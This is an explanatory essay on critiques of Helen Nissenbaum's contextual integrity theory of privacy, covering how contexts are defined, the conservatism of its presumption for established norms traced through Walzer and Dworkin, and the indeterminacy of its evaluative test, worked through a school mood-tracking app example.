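# Critiques of contextual integrity: defining contexts, conservatism and indeterminacy

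## What contextual integrity claims and where critics object

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech. It holds that people keep their privacy as long as information about them flows according to the legitimate rules of the social setting it belongs to. In an example from Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), patients accept that a doctor may share their medical details with a specialist, but would be dismayed if the doctor sold those details to a marketing company. The details are equally sensitive in both cases, but they go to different recipients on different terms. Many older theories equate privacy with secrecy or with control over one's own information, whereas Nissenbaum treats control as only one of the many terms on which information can properly flow.

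The name dates from Nissenbaum's 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) gives the fullest account. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis described the theory as perhaps the dominant scholarly theory of privacy. He searched a legal database and found 151 works since 2019 that mention it, of which only ten criticised it and preferred another framework. American legislators, however, have mostly stayed with "notice and choice", under which a company may do much as it likes with personal data once it has disclosed the practice and given people a chance to refuse. Critics of contextual integrity object mainly to its procedure for getting from a description of a data practice to a verdict on it.

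### Privacy in public and after disclosure

The theory grew out of the question of how privacy could apply to information that nobody had hidden. Philosophers and judges had mostly defended privacy as protection for intimate matters or against the state, and neither defense covered what people did in plain view. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, set out the argument for leaving such information unprotected. Someone who walks downtown in a red sweater has shown it to everyone, and cannot then require other people to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it, because that would restrict their freedom for a trivial reason. She countered with the example of a man going about his business on a single day. One person sees him in chinos and a blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a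 fourth watches him march for gay and lesbian rights. None of these observations need trouble him by itself, but a database that combined them could, and companies were already building such databases. In 1990 the software firm Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with facts and guesses about some 120 million Americans, then cancelled it after about 30,000 letters of protest. Executives still insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy, since it drew only on the public domain. In Nissenbaum's view, the protesters had no agreed principle that explained why they were right.

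Similar reasoning governed information that people give to companies. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the US Supreme Court held that people cannot legitimately expect privacy in what they voluntarily give to a third party (Reason, *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). The Trump administration relied on that doctrine in Chatrie v. United States, in which police had identified a bank robber from Google's records of which phones were near the scene. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the constitution's privacy protections cover phone location data. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people keep their expectation of privacy even when they opt into Google's location history (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The constitutional rule restrains only the government, but Nissenbaum makes a wider claim that the availability of information does not by itself entitle anyone, including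 companies, to collect it or pass it on. Her lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2025) used the current example of Clearview, a firm that has scraped more than 30 billion photographs from public websites and whose service American police have used over a million times.

### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

Nissenbaum uses "context" to mean a social sphere such as health care, education, politics or family life, although other people have used the word for a technology, an industry or a business model. The picture of society as a set of spheres with their own rules owes much to the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Each context has its own roles, usual activities, norms and purposes. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) put the purposes first because they define the context. A context does not depend on a building, so doctors owe their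 patients confidentiality over the telephone as much as in the consulting room.

An informational norm is a written or unwritten rule about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. A complete norm has five parameters, which *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) illustrates with a mortgage application. The applicant signs a waiver that lets the bank obtain a credit report from Equifax. The applicant is the subject (the person the information is about), Equifax is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the entries in the credit report are the information type. The signed waiver is the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared. Other transmission principles include "in confidence", "by legal order" and "for sale".

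Anyone who leaves out a parameter can miss the change that matters. A street camera changes the transmission principle even if the information stays the same. Pedestrians can see which passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching through the camera, so the flow is no longer reciprocal. Defenders of street cameras miss this change when they argue that passers-by could see the same people anyway. Roles matter too. A school must tell parents how their child is doing, but Nissenbaum asks whether a university needs the student's permission to do the same.

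### The two-step test

The 2010 book lays out a nine-point procedure for judging a new practice, and Diamantis condenses it into two steps, one descriptive and one evaluative.

In the descriptive step, the analyst identifies the context and its entrenched norm, which is the informational norm established there before the new practice arrived. The analyst then compares the new flow with that norm. If the actors, the information type or the transmission principle has changed, the analyst records a prima facie violation, which counts against the practice until the evaluation is done, even though nobody has yet shown any harm. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the entrenched norm because she thinks it reflects a compromise society has already reached, and she lets it stand unless someone can show that the new practice is morally superior.

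The evaluative step weighs the new flow against the old one in three layers:

1. The interests of those affected, meaning the benefits they enjoy and the costs and risks they run, including shifts in power between them.
2. General moral and political values such as fairness, autonomy, democracy and equal treatment.
3. The purposes of the context.

Much policy analysis already considers interests and general values. Nissenbaum adds contextual purposes, which she uses to settle conflicts that interests and values leave unresolved. For example, doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, whatever the patient would prefer. Nissenbaum finds this acceptable because it serves the purposes of health care, not because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. She discussed a subtler case, voting, in a short earlier essay with the same title as the book (Nissenbaum, in *Privacy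 in Context*). Citizens vote in secret, which gives rich and poor an equal voice, but their representatives vote openly, even though they too can be bribed or intimidated, because accountability matters more in their case.

### A school app, step by step

Suppose a secondary school gives its pupils an app. Every morning each pupil taps one of five faces, from miserable to cheerful, and the app sends the entry and the pupil's name to the school counsellor, who can scroll back through the whole term. Until now the counsellor has heard about unhappy pupils only when they came to talk or when a teacher noticed something worrying and passed it on.

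The app's records could belong to several contexts. The school setting suggests education, and Nissenbaum advises starting at a familiar level like that and then looking for smaller contexts nested inside it, such as counselling. But a daily record of low mood is also something a clinician might keep, which suggests health care, and the company that runs the app may prefer to think of itself as serving customers. The choice of context affects how people expect the record to be shared. In education, staff commonly tell a colleague when they are worried about a pupil. In health care, a record of someone's mental state starts out confidential, and the patient (or a parent) would expect to be asked before it was shared.

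The first objection concerns the individuation of contexts, or how to decide where one context ends and another begins, and which one a given information flow belongs to. Critics say that the theory offers no reliable way of doing this, and that each party to a dispute will describe the setting in the terms that suit it. Since the context supplies the norm, the choice of context may decide the verdict. For instance, Nissenbaum likens searching the web to research in a library, and infers that search histories should be strictly confidential. Diamantis expects Google to answer that its users are consumers of a service, or else the product it offers to advertisers.

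Say that the analyst settles on education. The entrenched norm is then the school's existing practice, and the comparison comes out like this:

| Parameter | Before the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A pupil who is troubled, or seems to be | Every pupil |
| Sender | The pupil in person, or a teacher | The pupil, by way of the app and its operator |
| Recipient | The counsellor | The counsellor |
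| Information type | What the pupil chose to say, or a teacher's impression | A daily mood score, stored as a series |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, if the pupil came; on cause for concern, if a teacher did | Automatically, every school day |

Only the recipient has stayed the same. A change in one parameter would have been enough for a prima facie violation, so the analyst records one, and the school must now show that the app is better than what it replaces. If the school had only moved the teachers' reports from paper notes to email, with the same people reading them on the same terms, the flow would have matched the norm and the analysis could have ended there.

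The old practice is presumed acceptable, but it may not be. Perhaps the teachers at this school notice the pupils who cry and overlook the ones who go quiet, or mistake some children's distress for bad behaviour. The comparison would not reveal this, because it measures only how far the app departs from existing practice. Critics therefore object to the presumption for entrenched norms. They argue that norms often become established because they suit the people with power, so a rule that favours established norms also protects injustice. The people whom the old norm served badly bear the whole burden of making the case for change. Nissenbaum saw the difficulty early. She called the theory "inherently conservative" without its evaluative step, and in 2019 she still described the complete version as conservative, though open to change.

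The evaluation then starts with the interests of those affected. Some pupils who would never have gone to the counsellor may get help sooner. Others will have a bad fortnight on record and face questions about it that they would rather avoid. The counsellor learns more but has several hundred records to read, and the operator acquires data about children. Among general values, autonomy counts against the app, since pupils no longer decide when to confide in an adult. Fairness could count for it, if the app finds quiet pupils whom teachers miss, or against it, if the scores bring some groups of pupils under closer watch than others.

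Nissenbaum's list of the purposes of education includes knowledge, intellect, creativity and their fair distribution. Miserable pupils probably learn less, so an app that gets them help early serves those purposes. But Nissenbaum also argues that patients who fear where their medical information will end up may lie to their doctors or avoid them altogether, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same could happen with the app. Pupils who discover that tapping the miserable face gets them summoned can tap the cheerful one every morning instead. The counsellor would then be falsely reassured all term, and perhaps fewer pupils would visit.

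The analyst now has to recommend an option, such as the app as it stands, the old practice, or a version with a different transmission principle, in which an entry reaches the counsellor only when the pupil chooses to send it. Critics object that the test is indeterminate at this point, meaning that it fails to select one verdict even when competent people apply it in good faith. There are many values to weigh and their meanings are disputed, and Diamantis complains that the theory neither ranks them nor settles whether a context's own purposes outweigh general ones. Two careful analysts could agree on every fact about the mood app and still give the school opposite advice, without either misapplying the test.

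## The presumption in favour of established norms, 1983–2010

The mood app had to be justified against an older arrangement that nobody at the school had ever had to defend. Nissenbaum's reasons for giving established norms this advantage go back to *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer's book about how a society should distribute its goods. She built on his spheres when she introduced contextual integrity in 2004. By then philosophers had argued for two decades about whether people's shared understandings can serve as a standard for judging how they live.

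### Walzer's spheres

Walzer starts from the claim that goods are social creations. People work out together what a public office, a medical treatment or a holiday is for, and Walzer thinks that anyone who understands what a good means to those people also understands who should have it and why. He therefore offers no single set of principles for all goods. Reiner (2025) explains in *Walzer and Justice* that Walzer wants different goods to go to different people for different reasons. These reasons vary with time and place. The ancient Athenians put on free public drama because they regarded it as a need, yet they did little for the poor. Medieval Christians thought a church office should go to someone learned and pious, so by their own understanding selling one was unjust.

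For Walzer, each kind of good has its own sphere, with its own rule of distribution. In his own society, medicine should go to those who need it, honours to those who deserve them, places in higher education to the talented, and wealth to those who do well in the market. He accepts that some people will do better than others within each sphere, but he calls it tyranny when people use what they hold in one sphere to rule another, as when a rich man buys votes. One of his examples is George Pullman, the maker of railway carriages, who built a town around his factory and tried to own his workers' lives as he owned their machines. If the spheres were kept apart, there would still be plenty of inequality, but nobody would come out on top in every sphere.

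Contextual integrity applies the same scheme to information. Nissenbaum decides who should receive a medical record in the way Walzer decides who should hold an office, by looking to the rules of the sphere concerned. A firm that buys pharmacy records to decide whom to hire behaves rather like Pullman, since it uses what money can buy to gain power over people in a sphere where money should not decide. Nissenbaum kept Walzer's vocabulary, describing public surveillance as an injustice and a form of tyranny. She also kept the method his critics had attacked, which finds the standard for a practice in the understandings of the people who live with it.

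### Dworkin, Cohen and the caste society

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and doubted that a modern society has the kind of shared understandings Walzer needs. Walzer took tax-funded medical research and free care for some of the old and the poor as signs that Americans assign medicine to the sphere of need. But Americans also let the rich buy much better care than the poor can get, and Dworkin saw no reason to leave that out of the "social meaning" of medicine. The social meaning of money in politics is no clearer. Wealth influences elections mainly by paying for television time. People who want limits on campaign spending say that money should not buy office, and their opponents say that limits violate property rights and free speech.

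Walzer had written that when people disagree about what a good means, a just society must be "faithful to the disagreements" and provide channels for expressing and settling them. Dworkin found this mysterious, because a country has to decide whether political action committees may finance campaigns, and it cannot be faithful to both sides. The law professor Linda Mullenix (1984) made a similar complaint in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, arguing that Walzer took too little account of social diversity and offered no clear method for resolving conflicts.

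Dworkin's other objection concerned societies that do agree. On Walzer's account, a caste system is just wherever the society's traditions accept it, and distributing goods equally there would be unjust. Dworkin objected that people can always ask whether a settled arrangement is fair, however firm the tradition behind it, and so he called justice "our critic not our mirror". The philosopher Erin Kelly (2001), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, later added the case of the metics, resident foreigners in ancient Greece whom the citizens governed without their consent. Walzer called those citizens tyrants, but he saw no clear grounds for claiming that the metics should have had citizenship, because the Greek understanding of citizenship did not extend to them.

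The philosopher Joshua Cohen presented the difficulty as a dilemma in his *Review of "Spheres of Justice"* (1986). A critic who wants to judge a community by its own values must first identify them. If she infers them from the community's practices, the practices will automatically match the values, leaving her nothing to criticise. If she identifies them in some other way, they may well conflict with the practices, but it is hard to show that they are the community's values, because the best evidence for what people value is how they live.

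The dilemma arises in a caste village where the upper castes own the land. A visitor who infers the meaning of land from who owns it will conclude that the upper castes should own it. If she relies instead on a passage of scripture about the equality of souls, or on what lower-caste villagers tell her in private, the village elders will reply that she has picked out a minority opinion, and that a thousand years of practice show what the village believes.

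A privacy analyst can run into the same trouble. Suppose teachers at the school with the mood app have always passed on what pupils told them in confidence. If the norm is whatever the teachers do, they have never broken it. The analyst could say instead that the true norm is confidentiality and that the teachers have been breaking it for years, but she would then have to explain how she knows this.

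### Walzer's reply

Walzer answered Dworkin that July in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that social critics seldom invent their principles. They appeal to principles their neighbours already know, and complain that some good has gone to people who should not have it on the society's own understanding of that good. For example, the wealthy buy and sell offices, punishment falls on the poor instead of the guilty, or the Party keeps the best goods for its members. In each case the dissenter can point to a principle that the rulers themselves profess.

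This is a fair reply to half of Cohen's dilemma. People show what they value in their speeches, their professional codes, what they teach their children and their embarrassment when caught, as well as in their practices. If a hospital promises confidentiality but its clerks look up their neighbours' records, critics can object without an outside theory of privacy, because the hospital has posted its promise and the clerks hide what they are doing from their supervisor.

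Walzer also distinguished disagreement inside a tradition from disagreement between traditions. He thought Americans who argue about affirmative action disagree inside one, because both sides accept that offices have something to do with talent and performance. Where people with radically different understandings live together, he thought politics may have to substitute for justice while a common life develops. For arguments inside a tradition, he proposed to interpret a society's moral life the way Hercules, the judge of superhuman learning in Dworkin's work on law, decides hard cases, by working out the principles underlying existing law. He said little about caste, beyond complaining that Dworkin had given a very partial account of his view.

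In a rejoinder printed with the letter, Dworkin objected that Walzer had not explained what makes one interpretation better than another. The American record on medicine allows at least three interpretations: medicine belongs to the market, and the public programmes are mistakes; it belongs to the sphere of need, and the privileges of the rich are the mistake; or the existing compromise is itself the principle. When several readings fit the record, Hercules picks the one that comes closest to what justice requires in the abstract. If Walzer did the same, he would concede that justice does not depend on convention. Otherwise, Dworkin wrote, "the tradition runs out where the dispute begins".

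In practice somebody's interpretation has to prevail, and Kelly takes Walzer to mean the majority's, reached through democratic politics. Kelly asks why people with unpopular views should feel bound by it. Walzer answers that the dominant morality has shaped everyone's identity, including theirs. Kelly finds this too permissive because it overlooks conflicts and inequalities within a community, and argues that a minimum standard of justice should hold even where local values don't support it.

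Walzer's reply therefore works best where a society fails to live up to the values it professes, as many do. It is much less effective for a village that both professes and practises hierarchy. Reiner, one of Walzer's defenders, thinks that critics can still find deep agreement beneath today's political polarisation, but in the same volume the sociologist Steven Lukes asks, in the title of his chapter, whether shared understandings survive.

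### Getting used to surveillance

A presumption in favour of established norms protects a caste system because it is old, even though it was unjust from the beginning. The Canadian law professor Lisa Austin raised a different problem in *Privacy and the Question of Technology* (2003). If social norms set the standard for privacy, then once people are used to being watched, watching them no longer violates that standard. The presumption protects even an excellent norm only while it lasts, and then protects whatever replaces it.

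The Lotus database shows that common practice can change a norm within a decade. Public protest stopped the database, but Nissenbaum observed that by 1998 ordinary commercial data gathering had far surpassed it in scope. An analyst who took the norm from current practice would have recorded a violation in 1990 and perhaps none eight years later, though the later databases held more about more people. Norms can also drift so gradually that no single step looks like a departure.

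American constitutional law has the same weakness. Since Katz v. United States (1967), the courts have generally decided whether the police carried out a "search" by asking whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under Justice John Marshall Harlan's version of the test in that case, the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise the expectation as reasonable. Critics call this circular because people's expectations depend partly on what the courts have let the police do, and the courts then use those expectations to decide what the police may do next.

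A government could exploit this circularity. The Supreme Court conceded this in Smith v. Maryland, the 1979 case about information given to third parties. The Court noted that if the government announced on national television that it would enter any home without a warrant, people might stop expecting privacy in their homes. In such a case, it said, a court would have to ask what people ought to be able to expect. That avoids the absurd result, but it gives up actual expectations as the test.

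In Kyllo v. United States (2001), agents aimed a thermal imager at a house from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court held that this was a search, in part because the device was not in general public use. On that reasoning, the protection could weaken once enough people bought thermal imagers. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that critics had often called the Katz test circular.

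In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum calls this doctrine "conceptually closely allied" to contextual integrity and says that it has served usefully in countless cases. She therefore needs a way to distinguish expectations that deserve protection from those people have merely picked up by habit.

### The argument for the presumption

Nissenbaum's case for the presumption rests on what norms do for the contexts they belong to. Reconstructed from the 2004 article and the fuller statement in the 2010 book, it runs roughly as follows:

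1. Every context has purposes. Health care is there to make people well, and elections are there to let citizens choose who governs them.
2. The roles, activities and norms of a context make sense largely in relation to those purposes.
3. A norm that has lasted has usually survived complaints and adjustments by people who depend on the context. Settled norms therefore tend to serve its purposes and to strike a workable balance between the interests involved.
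4. New information systems change who learns what, often quickly and without much thought about what the old norm was doing.
5. A departure from a settled norm is therefore some evidence that a new practice will damage the context.
6. So the settled norm should stand until someone shows that the new practice is morally superior.

Medical confidentiality fits the argument well, since patients who cannot rely on it may lie or stay away. A hospital manager who wanted to share records more widely might treat the norm as a mere courtesy to patients and overlook how much of the information in the records is there only because of it.

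Nissenbaum's other example is the secret ballot. She writes that attempts to improve elections with new technology have shown how delicate a balance the old practices had achieved. Those practices had more or less succeeded in keeping each vote confidential, delivering a reliable and accountable count, and protecting voters from coercion and retaliation. A voting machine designer who thinks first about the count might add a printed receipt so that voters can check that the machine recorded their choice. But voters could also show the receipt to an employer, or to someone who has paid for their vote. Unmarked slips of paper in a common box had prevented this for generations, though few voters would have listed it among the box's functions.

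However, the history of the ballot also counts against the argument, because secrecy was once the new practice. British voters declared their choice in public until the Ballot Act of 1872, and open voting was a deeply entrenched norm. Its distinguished defenders included John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1861 that a vote is a public trust and that the public should see how each voter exercises it. Open voting also let landlords see how their tenants voted. An analyst who applied the presumption in 1860 would have recorded the secret ballot as a prima facie violation and told the reformers to prove their case, which they eventually did after about forty years of agitation.

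So the claim that lasting norms tend to serve a context's purposes is at best a generalisation with large exceptions. Complaints improve a norm only if the people it hurts can complain and be heard, which was hard in these cases. Tenants who could lose their farms were poorly placed to object to open voting, and neither metics nor low-caste villagers had much say in the rules they lived under. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Elizabeth O'Neill took up the charge of conservatism again in the 2020s.

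### The reply of 2010

*Privacy in Context* acknowledges that if conformity with existing norms is the measure, any practice that breaks with them counts as a problem, even a good one. Nissenbaum therefore treats a prima facie violation only as the start of an evaluation. A new practice can still be judged better than the established norm, as the duty to report certain diseases is.

She describes the evaluation itself as a comparison of how well the old and new practices promote the values of the context. That comparison favours neither practice. The demand that the new practice be shown to be superior does favour the old one, but it changes the result only when the two are about equal or the evidence is too thin to tell which is better. Evidence is usually thin in a new field, so the demand matters a good deal in practice, though its effect is narrower than the word "conservative" suggests.

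Nissenbaum addresses the worry that whatever is normal will count as right in how she defines the right to privacy. She describes it as a right to live in a world where our expectations about the flow of personal information are mostly met. She says these expectations are shaped "not only by force of habit and convention" but also by a general confidence that the flows support the main principles of social life, including moral and political ones. People may be used to companies tracking them from shop to shop, but under this definition that does not make the tracking legitimate if it undermines their autonomy without serving the purposes of shopping.

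This reply to Austin is sound in principle. Even after the old norm has gone, critics can still use the theory to condemn the surveillance that replaced it, by appealing to general values and the purposes of the context. But once a practice has itself become the norm, there is no violation to prompt an evaluation, so somebody has to decide to make one anyway.

The reply also moves contextual integrity away from Walzer. Dworkin had argued that choosing between rival readings of a tradition requires a standard from outside it, which Walzer could not accept without giving up his main thesis. Nissenbaum can accept it, because her evaluation already includes fairness, autonomy and democracy, and she does not have to show that a particular community lives by them. These values give her something like the external minimum that Kelly found missing in Walzer. Cohen's dilemma is therefore much weaker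 against the general values in her test.

Dworkin's objection still applies to the purposes of contexts, because someone has to say what health care is for. His three readings of American medicine can be restated as three accounts of its purpose: to treat the sick, to sell treatment to people who can pay, or to do some mixture of the two. The second account gives more support than the first to an insurer who wants to see patients' records. An analyst who infers the purpose from how American hospitals behave has to count billing as part of what they do, while one who infers it from an ideal of medicine has to justify that ideal to the insurer.

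### A conservative who accepts the label

Nissenbaum treats conservatism as a charge to answer, but Kieron O'Hara, a researcher at the University of Southampton, welcomes it. In *Where Shall We Draw the Line?*, O'Hara (2018) argues that conservatism could become a protector of privacy. By conservatism he means suspicion of change and innovation, in the tradition of the eighteenth-century politician and writer Edmund Burke, a definition that he says excludes Donald Trump and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. He remarks that a liberal defends ancient liberties because they are liberties, "while the conservative defends them because they are ancient". What conservatives defend depends on where they live. American conservatives want to keep their written constitution, for example, while British conservatives oppose adopting one. Supporters of Britain's National Health Service also often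 argue conservatively when they say that it is too deeply embedded in British life to break up.

Conservatives in O'Hara's sense doubt that anyone understands a society well enough to predict how an innovation will affect it. If an institution has long helped to sustain a complex society, they take that as a sign of its value, even if nobody can say exactly how the institution works. This is close to Nissenbaum's point about the ballot, and it helps to explain why a presumption could be reasonable even for people who don't value tradition for its own sake. O'Hara expects the conservative view to favour privacy over data.

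His own history casts doubt on the alliance, though. He writes that before modern times people had obscurity instead of privacy. They were not entitled to conceal anything, and were hard to see mainly because the state was weak and its records were poor. Much of what people miss about walking unrecognised through a city may have been this obscurity, in which case there was never a norm for a conservative to defend. Burke approved of widespread government surveillance in the 1790s, when he feared that revolutionary ideas would spread from France.

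O'Hara also holds that a consistent conservative may regret the destruction of a way of life but cannot try to rebuild it, since that would be social engineering like any other. Such a conservative therefore has no answer to Austin. She may resist the cameras while they are new, but a generation later she has to resist their removal. Nissenbaum can call for their removal at any time if she can show that the alternative is better, and to that extent she is not a conservative in O'Hara's sense.

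### What the presumption amounts to

Nissenbaum's theory gives little support to O'Hara's conservative, who treats a norm's age as a value in itself, since she gives up an old norm as soon as something better is available. Old norms still deserve some weight because people have disclosed information in reliance on them. If a patient told her doctor ten years ago about an abortion, on the understanding that it would stay in the consulting room, a new rule that opened her file would wrong her even if it were a better rule for the future. But a hospital could avoid this by applying the new rule only to new records. Reliance is therefore a reason to protect information people have already given, but it does not show that the norm should continue.

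Nissenbaum treats the fact that a norm is established as evidence that it serves some function, but the strength of that evidence varies. Medical confidentiality has a long record, doctors and patients both have reason to want it, and patients can stay away if it fails. Open voting in Britain also had a long record, but the people it exposed could not safely object. A data-sharing arrangement that a company introduced five years ago and disclosed in its terms of service has hardly any record, even if everyone now puts up with it. If the presumption rests on evidence of function, it should be strong in the first case, weak in the second and negligible in the third. Nissenbaum's rule does not make these distinctions at its first step, where any entrenched norm creates a presumption against a new practice that departs from it.

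The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. Whatever the age of the old norm, there is a reason to put this burden on the party that wants a new flow of information, which is often a company or government agency that knows what the system does and can afford to study it. Nissenbaum argues, in discussing a different question, that information is a more effective tool in the hands of the strong than of the weak, and that in a free market for personal data the needs of governments and large businesses drive what is on offer. It seems fair to ask such parties to go first, especially as nobody can take back information once it has spread. The same reasoning counts against the presumption when the weaker party wants the change, as with the tenants who wanted a secret ballot.

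The presumption is therefore most defensible as a burden of proof whose weight depends on the norm's record and on who is asking for the change. At the school with the mood app, the analyst would have to find out how the school came to rely on teachers' impressions, and whether the pupils this practice missed ever had a chance to say so. If they did not, the old practice deserves little deference. The school would still have to show that the app does some good, because the school wants a daily record of every child's mood and the children would have to supply it.

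## What counts as a context, 2011–2019

The analyst has to be sure that school practice is the right comparison for the mood app before she decides how much deference that practice deserves. The choice of context can change the verdict on the same disclosure. Suppose the counsellor sees that a fourteen-year-old has tapped the most miserable face on nine mornings out of ten, and forwards the scores to the girl's form teacher. This is ordinary by the norms of education, but a breach by the norms of health care, because nobody asked the girl first. By the norms of family life, the counsellor has told the wrong person, because parents expect to hear first that their child is unhappy and to decide which outsiders should know.

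Critics who say that contexts cannot be told apart may mean any of three things. Some mean that nobody has settled what kind of thing a context is, so that "education", a particular school and an app all seem to qualify. Others mean that contexts have no clear edges, so that nobody can say whether a school counsellor's office belongs to education or health care. Still others mean that a particular flow of information can be impossible to assign to a context even when everyone agrees what contexts are and where they end. Similarly, a lawyer may know exactly where the border between France and Germany lies and still not know which country's law governs a sale by a French firm to a German customer.

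### Birnhack's review

Michael Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, reviewed Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* for the journal Jurimetrics in 2011. He wrote that it signalled "the beginning of a new privacy paradigm", though he added that this would be easier to judge in hindsight. But in a passage that Diamantis quotes, he objected that the book's procedure only seems neutral, because many of its stages require the user to make normative judgments, which depend on "the eyes of the beholder".

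Because he wrote of many stages, the objection applies to more than the final weighing of values. An analyst may already be evaluating when she names the context, even though this looks like sociology that she could complete before taking a view on anything. Filing the mood scores under education makes it easy for teachers to see them, while filing them under health care makes it hard. If she chooses between the two by asking which result she would prefer, she has done the evaluation early and without saying so.

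Judgment need not be arbitrary. Doctors use it in diagnosis, and when they disagree they can order further tests. Birnhack's point is damaging only if two analysts who disagree about the context have no similar way to test their judgments. He later defended the older view of privacy as control over one's own information in *In Defense of Privacy-As-Control (Properly Understood)* (2023), where he jokingly suggested that European privacy scholars receive it better than American ones. That view has at least one advantage here, because an analyst can find out whether the girl agreed to the transfer without deciding which context she was in.

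### Respect for context

In February 2012 the Obama White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles. Six of them resembled the fair information practices that governments had endorsed for decades. The other, "Respect for Context", was new and gave consumers a right to expect that companies would handle their data in "ways that are consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data". Privacy campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation cautiously welcomed the document, as did Google and Intel, and Time magazine found it remarkable that Silicon Valley was not outraged.

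Nissenbaum suspected that the two sides agreed only because they understood the principle differently. She reviewed the comments that companies and associations had sent to the government, and in 2015 she sorted their uses of "context" into four readings. To show why the differences mattered, she applied each reading to an American statute that limits when a telephone company may listen to its customers' calls.

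| Context read as | Who leaned towards this reading | What a telephone company could do with calls |
|---|---|---|
| Technology platform | Google, AT&T, Intuit, and the White House report in places | Whatever its equipment makes possible |
| Business model | Google, AT&T, TRUSTe, the Online Publishers Association | Whatever it expects to pay, such as scanning calls for customers' interests or selling access to them |
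| Sector or industry | TRUSTe, Intuit | Whatever the industry adopts as standard practice |
| Social domain | Nissenbaum | Listen only as far as it must to run the service and protect its property |

Several companies appear twice because they were not defending a theory of context. AT&T wanted firms to be free to describe their uses of data in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". The Online Publishers Association, whose members included news sites, described a trusted relationship between its members and their readers, and said members sometimes collected information in the context of that relationship to target advertising. TRUSTe, which certifies other companies' privacy practices, wanted limits on data use to reflect the needs of each business model, but it also praised the American practice of writing separate privacy laws for credit, banking and health.

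Nissenbaum objects that the first three readings let the wrong party set the standard. If the platform is the context, people may do with information whatever the platform allows. When users became able to delete the cookies that tracked them from site to site, advertisers turned to workarounds such as browser fingerprinting, and under the platform reading nobody could have complained. Under the business-model reading, every firm writes its own rules. She thinks somewhat better of sectors, since an industry might agree on good practice, but she warns that in the information industry "the proverbial fox would be guarding the henhouse". She adds that if regulators expanded the list of sectors to include politics, religion and the family, they would end up with something close to social domains anyway. She therefore proposed adding the word "social" to the principle, so that companies would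 have to respect the *social* context in which people gave their data.

### What the argument for social domains proves

Nissenbaum says she is asking which reading of "context" would take policy beyond business as usual, not which is correct. That gives a privacy campaigner a good reason to adopt her reading, but AT&T could accept the whole argument and still prefer business as usual.

Part of Nissenbaum's case should persuade even AT&T, because it doesn't depend on one's view of privacy. On the business-model reading, a company respects the context by doing what it has decided to do, so it can never fail to respect it. Nissenbaum points out that on the platform reading, Mark Zuckerberg was right by definition when he said that Facebook had changed the norms, because it had changed the flows. A right that no company could violate would be worthless, and the White House presumably meant the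 right to constrain companies. This is a sound objection to both readings. It doesn't apply to the sector reading, since a firm can break its industry's code. It also doesn't show that contexts must be social domains, because rules written by a regulator would be just as independent of the company.

Her evidence about what people expect does more to show what contexts are. Fitbit, which makes exercise trackers, and Uber, the taxi service, both reach their customers through phone apps, yet people could reasonably expect the two companies to treat their information differently. In 2010 Google tried to build a social network called Buzz out of its email service. People use email in many unconnected parts of their lives, and they were furious that Buzz joined those parts up, even though it was an obvious technical step and a good business response to Facebook. If expectations follow social roles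 and activities in this way, a context is probably something like a social domain.

Someone must still decide which context a flow belongs to. Data from a wristband that counts steps and measures a pulse could belong to health care or recreation, both of which Nissenbaum lists as spheres. She also lists commerce and the marketplace, so a company could accept her amendment in full and reply that its customers were shopping. The amendment would be a real gain because the company could no longer claim that its own business model was the context, but the choice of sphere would still be open to dispute.

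### How computer scientists used the word

Engineers who wanted to build privacy into software had to give "context" a definite meaning, and they gave it several. Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum (2017), in *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science*, reviewed twenty computer science papers that drew on the theory. They asked of each paper whether its contexts were:

- abstract kinds of setting, such as hospitals in general, or concrete ones, such as a particular hospital in Manhattan;
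- social or technical;
- stable, like the Oval Office, or produced by what people do, like a flash mob;
- sources of norms, or mere descriptions of a situation;
- posited in a model or discovered in data.

Nissenbaum treats contexts as abstract, social and a source of norms. The reviewers coded only three of the twenty papers as using the word in exactly that sense, and Nissenbaum co-wrote two of them. Three more papers combined that sense with a technical or concrete one. Eleven papers treated a context as only a description, without norms.

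Much of this came from older research on computers embedded in everyday objects. Engineers in that field used "context" to mean any information about the situation of a person, place or thing that mattered to the use of a device, typically location, identity and current state. One reviewed paper, a study of Android phones by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues (2015), applies that meaning to Nissenbaum's theory. The researchers gave 36 people phones that recorded every time an app used protected data. In a week the phones logged 27 million requests, three-quarters of them from apps that the user could not see running. When the participants were later shown examples, they were more inclined to block a request if the app had been running in the background.

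The researchers counted these hidden requests as violations of contextual integrity. They did not ask whether the app was for health or for games, or whether an app of that kind should know its user's location at all, so the study offers little evidence about social domains. It does suggest that more than the domain matters, because people cared whether an app was on the screen, which has nothing to do with education, medicine or any other sphere. Benthall and colleagues accepted this point and concluded that the theory needed an account of how abstract spheres relate to concrete situations.

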